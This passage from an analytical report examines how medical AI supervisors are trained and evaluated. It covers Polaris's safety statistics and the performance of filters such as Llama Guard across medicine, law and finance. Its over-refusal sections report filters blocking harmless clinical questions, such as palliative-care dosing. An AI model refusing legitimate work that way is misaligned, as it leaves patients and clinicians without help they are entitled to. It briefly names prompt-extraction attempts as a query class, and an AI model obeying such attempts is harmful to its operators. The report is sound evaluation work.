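The paper also does not say whether the company tested the primary model alone by replaying recorded calls or by running it without specialists on live patients. The table describes the tests as real conversations, and the paper says that the clinical error rates come from audits of past patient calls. If the company replayed recorded calls, the patient's words would still be responses to what Polaris had originally said.

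The error rates may also have different denominators. The rates attributed to the three clinical specialists (0.005% for laboratory values before rounding, 0.01% for medicines and 0.07% for escalation) add up to 0.085%, close to the 0.1% of all connected calls that the company says contained a clinical error. This suggests that the specialists' rates also cover all calls, including those in which the patient never mentioned a medicine or symptom. If the primary model's 3.1% error rate covers only conversations about medicines, the improvement is smaller than it appears.

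The escalation error rate can depend heavily on which calls are counted in the denominator. Patients mention a symptom in 2.74% of the scheduling calls, or 274 in 10,000. An escalation error rate of 0.07% would mean 7 errors in those 10,000 calls. If all 7 occurred when a patient mentioned a symptom, the error rate in the 274 relevant calls would be about 2.6%.

Specialists also depend on accurate speech recognition. If the software mishears a drug name as another real drug, the medication specialist may check the wrong drug. The error rate for recognising medical speech was 7.3% with or without the specialists. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that many apparent reasoning errors begin with misheard words. The system has a separate check for one-word answers, because "no" can sound like "now", and this check reduced errors on those answers from 2.4% to 0.2%.

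Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* (2026) describes a fuller test of the fifth version, with results for the primary model alone and for the constellation, which adds 31 models. Three nurses independently labelled each of 3,400 call transcripts for escalation, and a senior clinician settled cases on which they disagreed too much. The constellation scored 99.75% (95% confidence interval 99.54% to 99.87%), equivalent to about eight or nine errors. The drug tests have about 300 cases each, so even a perfect score on one would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 1%.

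The product page reports that the drug safety score rose from 87.19% in the fourth version to 99.95% in the fifth, and the escalation score from 95.56% to 99.75%. The benchmark description lists the fourth version only as a primary model, so the company may be comparing an old model without specialists to a new one with them. A score of 87.19% also implies far more errors than the 3.1% medication error rate in the table above, so the results clearly depend on how difficult the test is.

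### What 306,965 test calls measured

The company's largest safety study used a method called RWE-LLM ("real-world evaluation of large language models"). Despite the name, the calls were tests in which clinicians posed as patients. Mukherjee and colleagues report that 6,527 US clinicians (6,294 nurses and 233 physicians) assessed 306,965 interactions.

The review had three tiers. The clinician who took part in the call flagged any safety concern. Nurses working for Hippocratic AI then decided whether the concern was valid and how serious it was, and physicians settled the complex cases. The categories were correct advice and errors that could cause no harm, minor harm, severe harm or death.

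The later reviewers examined only flagged concerns, so an error that the first clinician missed would count as correct advice. This may matter most for omissions, such as a follow-up question that the system never asked. The company also recruited and paid the clinicians, and its own nurses could reject their concerns. The results are more informative than a model judge's scores because thousands of people with clinical training took part. However, they don't include an estimate of how many errors the reviewers missed.

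Correct advice rose from about 80% in the earliest tests to 99.58% in the last of four versions. Advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.89% to 0.08%, and advice that could cause severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00%. The 95% confidence interval for 99.58% runs from 99.53% to 99.63%, which is about the width expected from 64,000 calls, so the final result seems to rest on roughly a fifth of the 306,965 interactions. If none of those 64,000 calls contained advice that could cause severe harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 21,000.

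The improvement from 80% to 99.58% does not measure the effect of supervision. In a 2024 press release, Hippocratic AI says the 80% came from early prototypes with a single language model. Later versions added specialists, but they also had a larger primary model and new training data. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 2.0*, for example, describes a primary model six times the size of its predecessor. A fair test would have compared the newest primary model with and without the specialists on the same calls.

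Published accounts of the study also give conflicting figures. The preprint *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (2025) reports 6,234 clinicians and correct-advice rates of 96.79%, 98.75% and 99.38% for the first three versions of Polaris. A summary by the company's chief medical officer, *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025), gives the same results and a total of 307,038 calls. The 2026 paper gives a lower score for the first version, 93.23%, but the same scores for the other two. It does not list 99.58% as the score for any individual version.

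The revision changes the trend in the most serious errors. In the 2025 preprint, the rate of advice that could cause severe harm rose from 0.06% in the first version to 0.10% in the second, then fell to 0.00% in the third. In the 2026 paper, the first version's rate is 0.32%, so the rate falls with every new version. The later paper does not explain the difference.

The comparison with human clinicians is also weak. The 2026 paper compares the fourth version's 99.90% correct advice with 81.16% for clinicians. The clinicians' figures match those in the 2024 paper to two decimal places, and they come from a survey of 60 nurses who had posed as patients and spoken to other nurses. But the fourth version's score is supposed to cover all connected calls, most of which may have been easier than a test call designed to raise medical problems.

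### The record in live use

Mukherjee and colleagues say the company has used Polaris in more than 10 million real patient calls. They report a clinical error in 0.1% of connected calls and classify all of these errors as harmless. In 10 million calls, that rate would mean 10,000 errors. The company audits past calls and has language models score every new one, but the paper does not say how many calls clinicians reviewed to reach the 0.1% figure.

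The largest deployment it describes is at WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, where Polaris held nearly 2 million conversations from September 2024 to September 2025. It came to handle more than half of the primary-care appointments that patients booked by phone, and fewer than 3% of patients refused to talk to it. Average patient satisfaction ranged from 8.65 to above 9 out of 10 across programmes. These results show that a health system can use such agents widely and that many patients accept them, but not whether the specialists prevented harm.

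In June 2025, 3.4% of connected calls led to an immediate transfer to a person or a review by one within 24 hours. By August, after the change to the fourth version, 0.77% did. The reported rate of escalation errors also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%, so the company concludes that it reduced unnecessary handoffs without reducing safety.

That may be right, but the system could still have missed a meaningful number of cases despite the low overall error rate. Suppose all the escalations in August were necessary and every error was a failure to escalate. The system would then have missed about 8% of necessary escalations (0.07 of every 0.84), even though it made no escalation error in 99.93% of calls. To rule this out, the company would need to report how many patients needed escalation and how many of them the system missed.

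Hippocratic AI also limits the calls that Polaris takes. According to the company's *Built For Trust* (2026), its agents do not diagnose, prescribe, or handle hospice care, mental health disorders or children under two. Polaris's safety record is therefore little evidence of how the same design would perform in those areas. A patient can still mention suicidal thoughts on a call about something else, and the system is designed to transfer such calls to a nurse.

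Outside researchers have cited the company's results, but this does not verify them. The review *Large Language Models in Healthcare and Medical Applications* (2025) presents RWE-LLM as an example of robust safety validation in live environments, although the clinicians in that study posed as patients. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), who tested a medication checker on NHS records, write that researchers rarely evaluate medical language models on real clinical data or look beyond headline results. They were not writing about Polaris, but their criticism applies to its 99.9% safety score, which comes without the number of calls reviewed or an estimate of the errors reviewers missed.

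## How is a supervisor trained, and where do its labels come from?

A supervisor learns from example outputs with labels such as "safe" or "unsafe". Clinicians or a stronger model can grade the outputs to produce these labels. Developers can also plant an error in a good output, so they know the label in advance. Most projects mix these sources, and the choice of sources affects which errors the supervisor can recognise.

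Grading real outputs is the most direct way to get labels, but bad outputs are rare. In the earlier clinic example, where 2% of answers are unsafe, clinicians would have to read about 50,000 answers to collect 1,000 unsafe ones, which would take almost 1,700 hours at two minutes each. Some categories of output are rarer still. In *Backprompting* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2025), researchers at IBM and Princeton found health advice in only 8 of 5,000 real outputs from internal use.

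Clinicians also disagree on labels. For *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians independently marked the faulty steps in 1,000 chains of medical reasoning. They agreed on 84.7% of steps, or 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A supervisor that copied one physician perfectly would still disagree with another fairly often.

### Distillation without physician labels

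*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents MedVAL, a method that uses no physician labels in training. It trains a model to compare a generated text with its source, such as a summary with the original radiology report, and to grade the risk from 1 to 4. Expert review is unnecessary at grade 1, optional at grade 2 and required at grade 3, while grade 4 calls for an expert rewrite.

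The training data come from GPT-4o, which plays two parts:

1. As generator, it writes a clean output and a damaged one. The prompt for the damaged output sets a level of damage, δ, of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. At 0.67, for example, it requests inconsistencies that could plausibly affect a clinical decision.
2. As validator, it compares both outputs with the source, lists the errors and estimates the damage in each.
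3. The researchers keep the example only if the estimates are close enough to the damage they requested.
4. They fine-tune a model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the validator's assessments.

If *c* is the validator's estimate for the clean output and *d* its estimate for the damaged one, the score used in step 3 is

M = 1 − [*c*² + (*d* − δ)² + (*d* − *c* − δ)²] / 6.

The first two terms penalise a wrong estimate for either output, and the third penalises a wrong difference between them. Dividing by 6, the largest possible total, keeps M between 0 and 1. The researchers kept the 1,131 of 2,000 examples that scored at least 0.9.

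Suppose the prompt specifies damage of 0.67, and the validator rates the clean output 0 and the damaged one 0.33. M is 0.96, so the example stays in the training set. The set stores the validator's estimate of 0.33, so the new model learns that review is optional for an error that was meant to require it. If the validator misses the error entirely, M falls to 0.85 and the example is excluded.

The formula only selects data. The training itself is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to make the validator's written assessment more probable.

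To test the trained supervisor, Aali and colleagues built a benchmark of 840 outputs from six tasks, including answers to medication questions, notes from consultations and Spanish translations of hospital records. Three of the tasks did not appear in training. The researchers randomly chose the level of error to request in each output. Twelve physicians then graded the outputs without knowing which contained planted errors, and their grades served as the answer key.

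The table shows results before and after training. F1 is the average across the four risk grades. For the other two columns, grades 3 and 4 count as unsafe.

| Model | F1 | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.128 → 0.429 | 8.6% → 91.9% | 4.0% → 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.259 → 0.465 | 67.0% → 78.8% | 34.9% → 21.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.428 → 0.527 | 85.8% → 83.9% | 35.7% → 24.8% |
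| GPT-4o mini | 0.474 → 0.540 | 78.4% → 84.8% | 19.3% → 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.545 → 0.587 | 83.5% → 79.2% | 13.9% → 9.4% |

After training, the small Qwen model graded risk better than the untrained Llama 3.3 70B (0.480) and the medical model MedGemma 27B (0.482). It came close to the untrained Claude Sonnet 4 (0.542) and GPT-4o. All these models are old by late-2026 standards, but the result suggests a hospital could run a useful checker on modest hardware.

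The study's headline result is a rise in average F1 for safe versus unsafe from 66% to 83%, but much of the rise comes from one model, Llama 3B. It flagged almost nothing before training and 44% of safe outputs afterwards. Without Llama 3B, the average rises from 79% to 83%. GPT-4o missed more unsafe outputs after training than before, although it also raised fewer false alarms.

More than half of the benchmark's outputs were unsafe. If the trained Qwen model performed equally well in the clinic example, it would catch 168 of the 200 unsafe answers but also flag about 2,430 safe ones, so only 6.5% of the answers it flagged would be unsafe.

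Most of Qwen's improvement came from its teacher, GPT-4o. Training on GPT-4o's unfiltered assessments raised Qwen's F1 from 0.428 to 0.511, and filtering them raised it further to 0.527. When Qwen generated and filtered its own training data, its F1 reached only 0.433. A model trained on GPT-4o's assessments probably also inherits many of GPT-4o's misjudgments.

Models did poorly where physicians disagreed. Agreement between physicians was 0.848 overall but 0.560 for summaries of patients' questions, and on that task even the trained GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.361. Aali and colleagues report that GPT-4o was no worse than a single physician, within a margin of 5 points, but that comparison used only 90 outputs and did not include the small model.

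### Synthetic examples for a narrow detector

Some organisations only want to know whether a chatbot is giving health advice. Cheng and colleagues define health advice as any explicit recommendation, good or bad, about what a person should do. Their detector should therefore flag both "avoid ibuprofen" and "take ibuprofen", and a separate process has to determine what happens next.

Their earlier paper, *Don't be my doctor!* (2024), introduced HeAL, a hand-labelled test set of 402 texts, 241 of which contain health advice. For training, they had public datasets of human-written text from medical research papers and online health forums, but the detector has to work on text from language models.

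Backprompting turns the human texts into model-written ones. The researchers give a passage to Llama 3.1 8B and ask what question the passage might answer. They put that question to the same model, and its reply becomes a new training example. For instance, a forum post about painkillers and kidney disease might become a question about safe painkillers and then a typical chatbot reply.

The original label may no longer fit the reply. Only 18% of replies that started from advice in research papers still contained advice, compared with 54% of those that started from forum advice. To avoid relabelling every reply by hand, the researchers sort the replies with an existing classifier and group similar ones into clusters. A person labels the reply at the centre of each cluster, and the rest of the cluster receives the same label. The published checks imply 20 clusters for each of three datasets,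 so about 60 human labels covered some 16,000 replies. In a spot check, 87.5% to 100% of the labels were right, depending on the dataset.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model with 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers) in two stages. The first stage used the human-written health datasets and synthetic text on general subjects, so that the detector would learn to ignore irrelevant material. The second used only synthetic replies generated from health advice.

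On HeAL, the detector was 85.3% accurate and GPT-4o was 81.6% accurate. The detector was more accurate because it raised 23 false alarms on the 161 texts without advice, compared with about 58 for GPT-4o. However, it missed 36 of the 241 texts with advice, while GPT-4o missed 16, so a hospital that cared most about catching advice might prefer GPT-4o.

The ranking also changed on the 5,000 real outputs. Cheng and colleagues favour the detector trained in only the first stage because its false alarm rate was 0.70%, compared with 2.86% (about 143 false alarms) after both stages. Their accuracy figures imply that the one-stage detector also missed 3 of the 8 pieces of health advice, while the two-stage detector missed none. Eight cases are too few to tell which is better at catching advice.

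*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's wider set of guardrails, which includes a health-advice detector trained on five academic datasets. The detector classified 85.07% of the texts in HeAL correctly, one text fewer than the backprompting detector. Synthetic data may therefore add little on this benchmark if enough human-written data is available. A separate policy manager uses the findings of all the detectors to pass, mask or block the text, so a company can change its rules on health advice without retraining the detector.

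To train a self-harm detector, DeLuca and colleagues searched real logs for examples. They trained a first detector on Reddit posts and ran it over a log of more than 156 million records. People then checked the records it flagged, and its false alarms became examples of harmless text. These examples teach the next detector to avoid the same false alarms, but this method cannot find the messages that the first detector missed.

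### A reward model from expert grades

Giuffrè, You and colleagues (2025) collected expert judgments on one condition, bleeding in the upper digestive tract, for their *Expert of Experts Verification and Alignment (EVAL) Framework for Large Language Models*. Five lead or senior clinical guideline authors helped write 13 questions and answered them in their own words.

EVAL uses these answers to rank whole models. Its similarity measure was fine-tuned on guideline paragraphs that did or did not match the experts' answers, and it compares the wording of each model's answers with the experts'. Across 27 model set-ups, the ranking correlated with accuracy at 0.81 to 0.91 on three sets of questions. The ranking can help a hospital choose a model, but the similarity measure is a poor check on a single answer, because an answer with one wrong number can closely resemble the right one.

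To check single answers, the researchers trained a reward model, which scores an answer to a question. They used answers that experts had marked as good (accurate, relevant and complete) or bad. Training reduces −log *p* for good answers and −log(1 − *p*) for bad ones, where *p* is the probability the reward model gives an answer of being good. The 7,150 answers covered only the same 13 questions, which five model set-ups had each answered ten times at each of 11 temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model picks its words).

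The reward model agreed with the experts on 87.9% of new answers from GPT-4 with access to guidelines. That average includes answers generated at very high temperatures, most of which were wrong and easy to reject. At temperatures below 1.2, where 88% of the answers were accurate, the reward model rejected 67% of the inaccurate answers and 10% of the accurate ones.

The researchers also used it to filter answers. GPT-4 wrote five answers to each question, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. Below a temperature of 1.2, this raised accuracy from 88.0% to 89.0%. The larger improvement in the paper's abstract, 8.36%, is a relative gain across all temperatures. This kind of filter sends an answer even when all five are bad, unless the developer adds a minimum score and a handoff.

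The tests reused the 13 training questions, so these figures are weak evidence of how the reward model would handle a new question. Giuffrè and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim the same performance on different clinical questions.

### Nurses, actors and corrected calls

Mukherjee and colleagues had no suitable dataset of long telephone calls with patients, so they staged calls to train Polaris. Clinicians wrote scripts for conditions such as heart failure, and the team invented patients with medicines, test results and personalities. Registered nurses then spoke with actors playing these patients.

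The actors had instructions to create situations for the specialist models to handle. They mispronounced drug names, gave a blood glucose reading when asked about blood pressure, or asked where to park. The nurses marked these events in the transcripts and noted what the relevant specialist should do, and their notes became training labels.

After training on these calls, the models took over the nurse's side of the conversation. Nurses reviewed the replies and rewrote poor ones, and the models then trained on the corrected calls. This focuses the nurses' time on mistakes the models actually make, including some that no scriptwriter would have anticipated.

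To train the medication specialist, nurses played patients who took the wrong dose, misunderstood the instructions or took medicines at irregular times. The model that evaluates doses learned to label each one as correct, high or low. The team also swapped in synonyms, changed numbers and deleted details at random, because real patients often describe their doses vaguely.

Finally, nurses ranked several replies from the primary model, putting medical safety first. If none was acceptable, they wrote a better one, which still had to follow the specialist models' instructions. This requirement keeps the models working together, but it also means the rewrites could not teach the primary model to resist a specialist's mistaken instruction.

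### Scoring each step of the reasoning

EVAL's reward model gives one score to a whole answer, while a process reward model scores every step of the reasoning and can expose an error even when the conclusion is correct. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the reasoning includes a made-up blood test result at step 5 but still reaches the right diagnosis.

At the end of each step, their model computes a value for "correct" (*z*₊) and one for "wrong" (*z*₋). The step's score is

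P(correct) = exp(*z*₊) / [exp(*z*₊) + exp(*z*₋)],

and the model flags the step if the score is below 0.5. To compare models, the researchers use

PRMScore = ½ F1(wrong steps) + ½ F1(correct steps),

which is the macro F1 described earlier, applied to steps.

To train one medical verifier, researchers started with correct reasoning for questions from seven medical datasets. Language models then inserted 14 types of error, such as changing a number, inventing a finding or removing a safety check. In China, 86 physicians reviewed the results. In a comparison over three training runs, physician review raised the share of wrong steps that the trained model caught from 70.1% to 76.7%, and cut the share of fully correct chains that it wrongly flagged from 5.6% to 2.1%. This is unusually direct evidence that physician review improves a medical verifier.

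The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, had a PRMScore of 86.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4%, the best of 20 general and medical models given only a prompt. The trained model had an advantage because its training included the same kinds of planted error. It caught 97.5% of wrong numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. The last two are omissions, such as failing to consider the woman's kidney function when reasoning about her sore back.

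Including chains with missing safety checks in a supervisor's training data raised its detection of missing checks by 20 percentage points, compared with including the same number of other examples. False alarms on fully correct chains rose by 1.6 points.

Step scores were less useful for choosing answers. When models wrote 64 chains of reasoning for each exam question, weighting each chain's vote by its step scores improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points over a simple majority vote. Picking the highest-scoring chain was worse than the majority vote in five of six tests.

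### What the training data leave out

A model asked to insert errors into text does not insert false claims that it treats as true, and those claims can end up in the "clean" examples instead. In MedVAL, GPT-4o would then grade such a claim as harmless, and the new model would learn to accept it. The risk is smaller when the source text contains the right answer, as it does in summarization, than when the source is only a patient's question about a medicine.

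Physicians can correct such examples, but Zheng and colleagues adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They discarded 1,600 of 14,982 candidate examples because the corrections failed this vote. The rule guards against slips by individual physicians, but it may also have removed cases in which a physician caught an error that the models missed.

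Planted errors can also make a verifier look better than it is. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, trained a step-by-step verifier on notes with planted errors. It distinguished reference notes from notes with errors 98.8% of the time, but picked the note that physicians preferred only 56.2% of the time. Physicians' preferences depend on more than safety, so the gap does not show how many dangerous errors the verifier would miss.

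EVAL and the later Polaris calls avoid part of this problem because experts judged mistakes that models had made without being told to. But EVAL covers only 13 questions, and the Polaris calls were staged, so they have the limits of any simulation.

Changing the primary model can also change a trained supervisor's error rates. When Giuffrè and colleagues applied their reward model to a fine-tuned GPT-4o, on the same 13 questions and at temperatures below 1.2, it caught 89% of the inaccurate answers, up from 67%, but wrongly rejected 27% of the accurate ones, up from 10%. A hospital that switched models without retesting its supervisor could see a similar rise in false alarms.

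Medical practice changes too. If a new guideline altered the threshold for a blood transfusion, EVAL's reward model could keep approving answers based on the old one until experts graded new answers and someone retrained it. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reliable medical verification must draw on authoritative clinical evidence. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) retrieves medical knowledge to check each step, and Polaris's medication specialist uses physician-approved tables. Staff can update such sources without retraining the model, but the model still has to apply them correctly. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the released Med-PRM model caught 83.8% of wrong steps but flagged so many correct ones that its PRMScore was only 56.1%.

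## Do general-purpose safety filters work in medicine, law and finance?

A hospital that cannot train its own supervisor can install a ready-made safety filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Some of these filters stop nearly all dangerous medical requests, but they are poor at recognising dangerous answers to innocent questions. In law and finance, the best filters catch most harmful requests, while some widely used ones catch almost none.

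### How a filter labels a text

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents Llama Guard 4, a language model with 12 billion parameters, as the company's latest safeguard model. The developer gives it a list of hazard categories and a conversation, and tells it to assess only the last message. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if the message is unsafe, adds the codes of the categories involved. The 14 standard categories include violent crimes, hate, self-harm and privacy, and developers can rewrite them.

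The sixth category, specialised advice, is a problem in medicine, law and finance because it covers any specialised advice in those fields, whether or not the advice is right. A clinic whose assistant is supposed to give some medical advice would have to remove or rewrite the category.

Google's ShieldGemma looks for four kinds of content: sexually explicit, dangerous, hateful and harassing. The prompt states one rule and asks whether the text breaks it. The score is the probability that the model's answer starts with "Yes", and the developer chooses the cut-off. Google warns on its *Model Page* that the results are highly sensitive to how the rule is worded. The text models have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, the newer ShieldGemma 2 checks images, so it does not replace the text models.

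OpenAI offers a free moderation service that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a September 2024 model whose categories cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not wrong medical advice.

Llama Guard 4 can check the user's request, the primary model's reply or both. According to NVIDIA's page, checking the reply gives the primary model a chance to handle a dangerous request safely. In Meta's own tests on English replies, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones.

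### Blocking dangerous medical requests

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested filters on 1,100 dangerous medical queries in ten categories, such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to a fetus. About 40% of these queries used professional or forensic language to look legitimate. For comparison, the researchers also tested the filters on 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam dataset. The filters checked each query before the primary model received it.

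Llama Guard 3 1B, a small, older version, blocked 98.6% of the harmful queries, and the smallest ShieldGemma blocked 98.5%. OpenAI's service blocked only 46%. The false alarm rates are 6.4% for Llama Guard and 1.3% for ShieldGemma in the paper's appendix, but 7.4% and 5.3% in its main results. The main results also list ShieldGemma as blocking 1,044 of the 1,100 harmful queries (94.9%) rather than 98.5%. The appendix's conclusion that ShieldGemma raises far fewer false alarms than Llama Guard is therefore uncertain.

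Llama Guard blocked harmless questions, including one about which drugs relieve severe breathlessness in dying patients and another about how intensive-care staff can prevent sedatives from suppressing breathing. A palliative care team's messages probably cover such topics more often than exam questions do, so the team might see more false alarms. Dangerous requests would also be rare in an ordinary clinic, so most blocked queries would be harmless even with a low false alarm rate.

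Li and colleagues also measured "safe helpfulness" (SH). A model judge, GPT-5 mini, scored each reply from 0 to 1. A reply scores 1 if it leaves out usable harmful details and gives informative, clinically appropriate guidance, while a bare refusal scores 0. For a question about overdosing, a reply that scores 1 might withhold the dose but explain how to get urgent help.

Without a filter, Llama 3.1 8B had an average SH score of 96.2%, because it usually withheld the dangerous details and offered safe guidance. With Llama Guard in front of it, the average fell to 1.3%. The filter replaced 98.6% of the replies with a standard refusal, which scored zero because it gave the user no guidance.

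The filter lowered the share of unsafe replies from 1.6% to 0.1%, or about 16 fewer in 1,100. It also blocked well over 1,000 queries that the model would have handled safely. OpenAI's service cut this model's SH score to 50.8% and left the share of unsafe replies unchanged at 1.6%.

The same filters were much more useful with a primary model that often gave unsafe replies. OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model, gave unsafe replies to 61.8% of the queries on its own and to 0.1% with Llama Guard. A hospital should therefore measure how its primary model handles dangerous requests before adding a filter.

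Two changes could preserve more of the guidance, though Li and colleagues tested neither. The filter could check replies instead of requests, so that safe, helpful replies reach the user. The block message could also include places to get help, as ECHO, the health assistant described earlier, does when it shows emergency contacts to a patient in crisis.

### Why filters block harmless questions

Harmless medical requests, like those in the *CLINIC* test of over-refusal, often contain alarming words. A filter that relies on individual words will tend to block such requests and may miss harmful requests written in neutral language.

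Broyde and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, measured how much small classifiers depend on telltale words such as "fake", "without" and "safely". They paired harmful medical requests with harmless ones about the same condition. In a harder version, they banned the telltale words from both kinds of request. The accuracy of a classifier built on a general-purpose text model fell from 88.4% to 80.1% on the harder version.

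Training on local rules worked much better. The researchers wrote four rules for an imaginary health company's assistant. It must not reveal personal data, use difficult language, agree with insults about the clinic, or diagnose, prescribe or steer patients towards a particular drug. They trained the classifier, including its underlying text model, on pairs of texts that followed or broke these rules. The trained classifier labelled 98.9% of new texts correctly and wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of the 500 acceptable ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a much larger model given only instructions, was 99.2% accurate.

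A clinic may therefore avoid most over-blocking by training a filter on its own rules. But a Gemini model wrote all the test texts, and each violation broke exactly one rule, so real messages would probably be harder to classify. The rules also concern what the assistant may discuss, so a filter can enforce them perfectly and still let an incorrect dose through.

### Harmful answers to innocent questions

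A filter trained to recognise violent crime can block a user who asks how to poison a relative with paracetamol without being caught, because the danger is clear from the request alone.

Suppose a mother asks how much paracetamol to give her feverish daughter, who weighs 10 kg. At 15 mg per kilogram, a single dose is 150 mg, but the primary model misplaces a decimal point and writes 1,500 mg. The question is innocent, and the reply is polite and contains no hate, crime or encouragement of self-harm.

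If Llama Guard applies its specialised-advice category literally, it will flag both the reply with the dangerous 1,500 mg dose and the correct reply, because both give medical advice. If the clinic removes that category, both replies are likely to pass. NVIDIA's version of the category also covers replies that present dangerous activities or objects as safe, but to apply that here the filter would need information on the right dose for the child's weight.

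Detectors trained to recognise health advice also do not judge whether the advice is right. Examples are the detector by Cheng and colleagues and the classifier in *Detecting sensitive medical responses in general purpose large language models* (Lopez-Martinez and Bafna, 2024), which was built to find unvetted advice and missing referrals.

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* contains the best available test of filters on harmful answers. Its benchmark pairs a safe and an unsafe response to the same medical question or case. Physicians checked 500 labels in each of three areas (safety, compliance and ethics) and found 96% to 99.2% of them correct. The table shows F1 scores; random guessing would score about 50 because half the responses are unsafe.

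| Checker | Average of eight text tests | Drug interactions | Drugs unsuitable for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 55.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 64.8 | 49.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 74.5 | 49.5 | 53.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.5 | 57.2 | 66.7 |
| LingSante MedGuard 27B | 86.5 | 59.1 | 63.1 |

The first three rows are general-purpose filters, and none did better than chance on drug interactions. Qwen3.5 4B, a language model with no special training as a filter, averaged almost 10 points higher than the best filter. Training a model to recognise hate and crime evidently does little to help it find medical errors.

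LingSante's own score is less impressive than it looks, because its developers built the benchmark and trained the model on similar tasks. Even with that advantage, it was only slightly better than a coin toss at finding drug interactions. A hospital that needs this check would probably do better to look up interactions in a drug database.

Another option is to tell the primary model which errors to avoid. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested this with six models on 171 patient questions. The instructions told the models to ask for clarification or describe what to look for, rather than guess facts about the patient's situation that they could not observe. This reduced errors, but on average 36.3% to 59.1% of answers still contained at least one, depending on the model. With the best combination of model and background information, 28.1% of answers contained an error.

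### Sorting questions by the response they need

A system can also reduce wrong answers by identifying what information a question requires before the primary model replies. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides users' queries into 21 classes for this purpose. Some cover unsafe queries, such as those containing sensitive personal data or attempts to extract the system's instructions. Eight cover safe clinical questions, grouped by whether a good answer needs the patient's data, medical sources, details of the app or a combination of these.

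For example, a drug database is enough to answer "What is metformin?" (a diabetes medicine), but "Can I take metformin during pregnancy?" also requires facts about the patient. A filter for harmful requests would allow both questions and do nothing more. A system using this taxonomy would flag that the second question needs the patient's record. For the woman with the sore back, it could retrieve her kidney results before the primary model writes about ibuprofen. This step doesn't check the finished reply, so a wrong dose could still reach the user.

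The researchers tested the taxonomy on Korean queries. They used GPT-4o mini to suggest labels and write extra queries for rare classes, and five people reviewed the whole dataset. They then trained five versions of BERT, a small and relatively old type of language model, on 1,600 queries from the eight information-seeking classes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given class definitions and up to 100 examples, were not consistently more accurate than the BERT models. Current large models might do better.

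When the small models had to choose among all 21 classes, the best classified 88.5% of queries correctly and the others between 79% and 86%. The models often confused questions that need medical sources with questions that any model can answer from general knowledge. One example asked about the outlook for patients after liver cancer surgery. If a question that needs sources is classified as general knowledge, the primary model would answer it from memory, without consulting a source.

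Seo and colleagues also found that unnecessarily detailed categories can reduce accuracy. When they split hate speech into nine classes, the best model's accuracy on all other queries fell from 86.2% to 77.4%. They conclude that a clinical system should use a single class for toxic messages, since it blocks them all anyway. However, the nine-class version also had nine times as many hate speech examples in its training data, which may explain part of the fall.

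### Harmful requests in law and finance

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters in eight domains, including law and finance but not medicine. The researchers extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents, including a report by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and guidance from state bar associations. They used language models with weak safeguards to write texts that broke these rules, then had each text rewritten as a harmless one on the same topic.

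The paper reports each filter's sensitivity (*s*) and F1 score. Since about half the texts are harmless, these imply a false alarm rate of roughly

*f* = 2*s* / F1 − *s* − 1.

The table shows the reported sensitivity and the false alarm rate calculated this way.

| Filter | Finance: harmful texts caught | Finance: false alarms | Law: harmful texts caught | Law: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
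| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86% | 4% | 74% | 11% |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 77% | 1% | 64% | 3% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 53% | 12% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 47% | 66% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45% | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 9% | 1% | 5% | 3% |

ShieldGemma 9B caught only 1% of the harmful texts in finance and 1.5% in law, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught even fewer. ShieldGemma's result is unsurprising because none of its four standard rules mentions fraud or forged documents.

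Llama Guard 4 flagged harmless legal texts about as often as harmful ones. Its specialised-advice category may be the reason, because a harmless text about a legal problem can look like legal advice. Llama Guard 3 1B did no better than chance in law or finance, although it blocked nearly all the dangerous queries in Li and colleagues' medical test. A good result in one field is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work in another.

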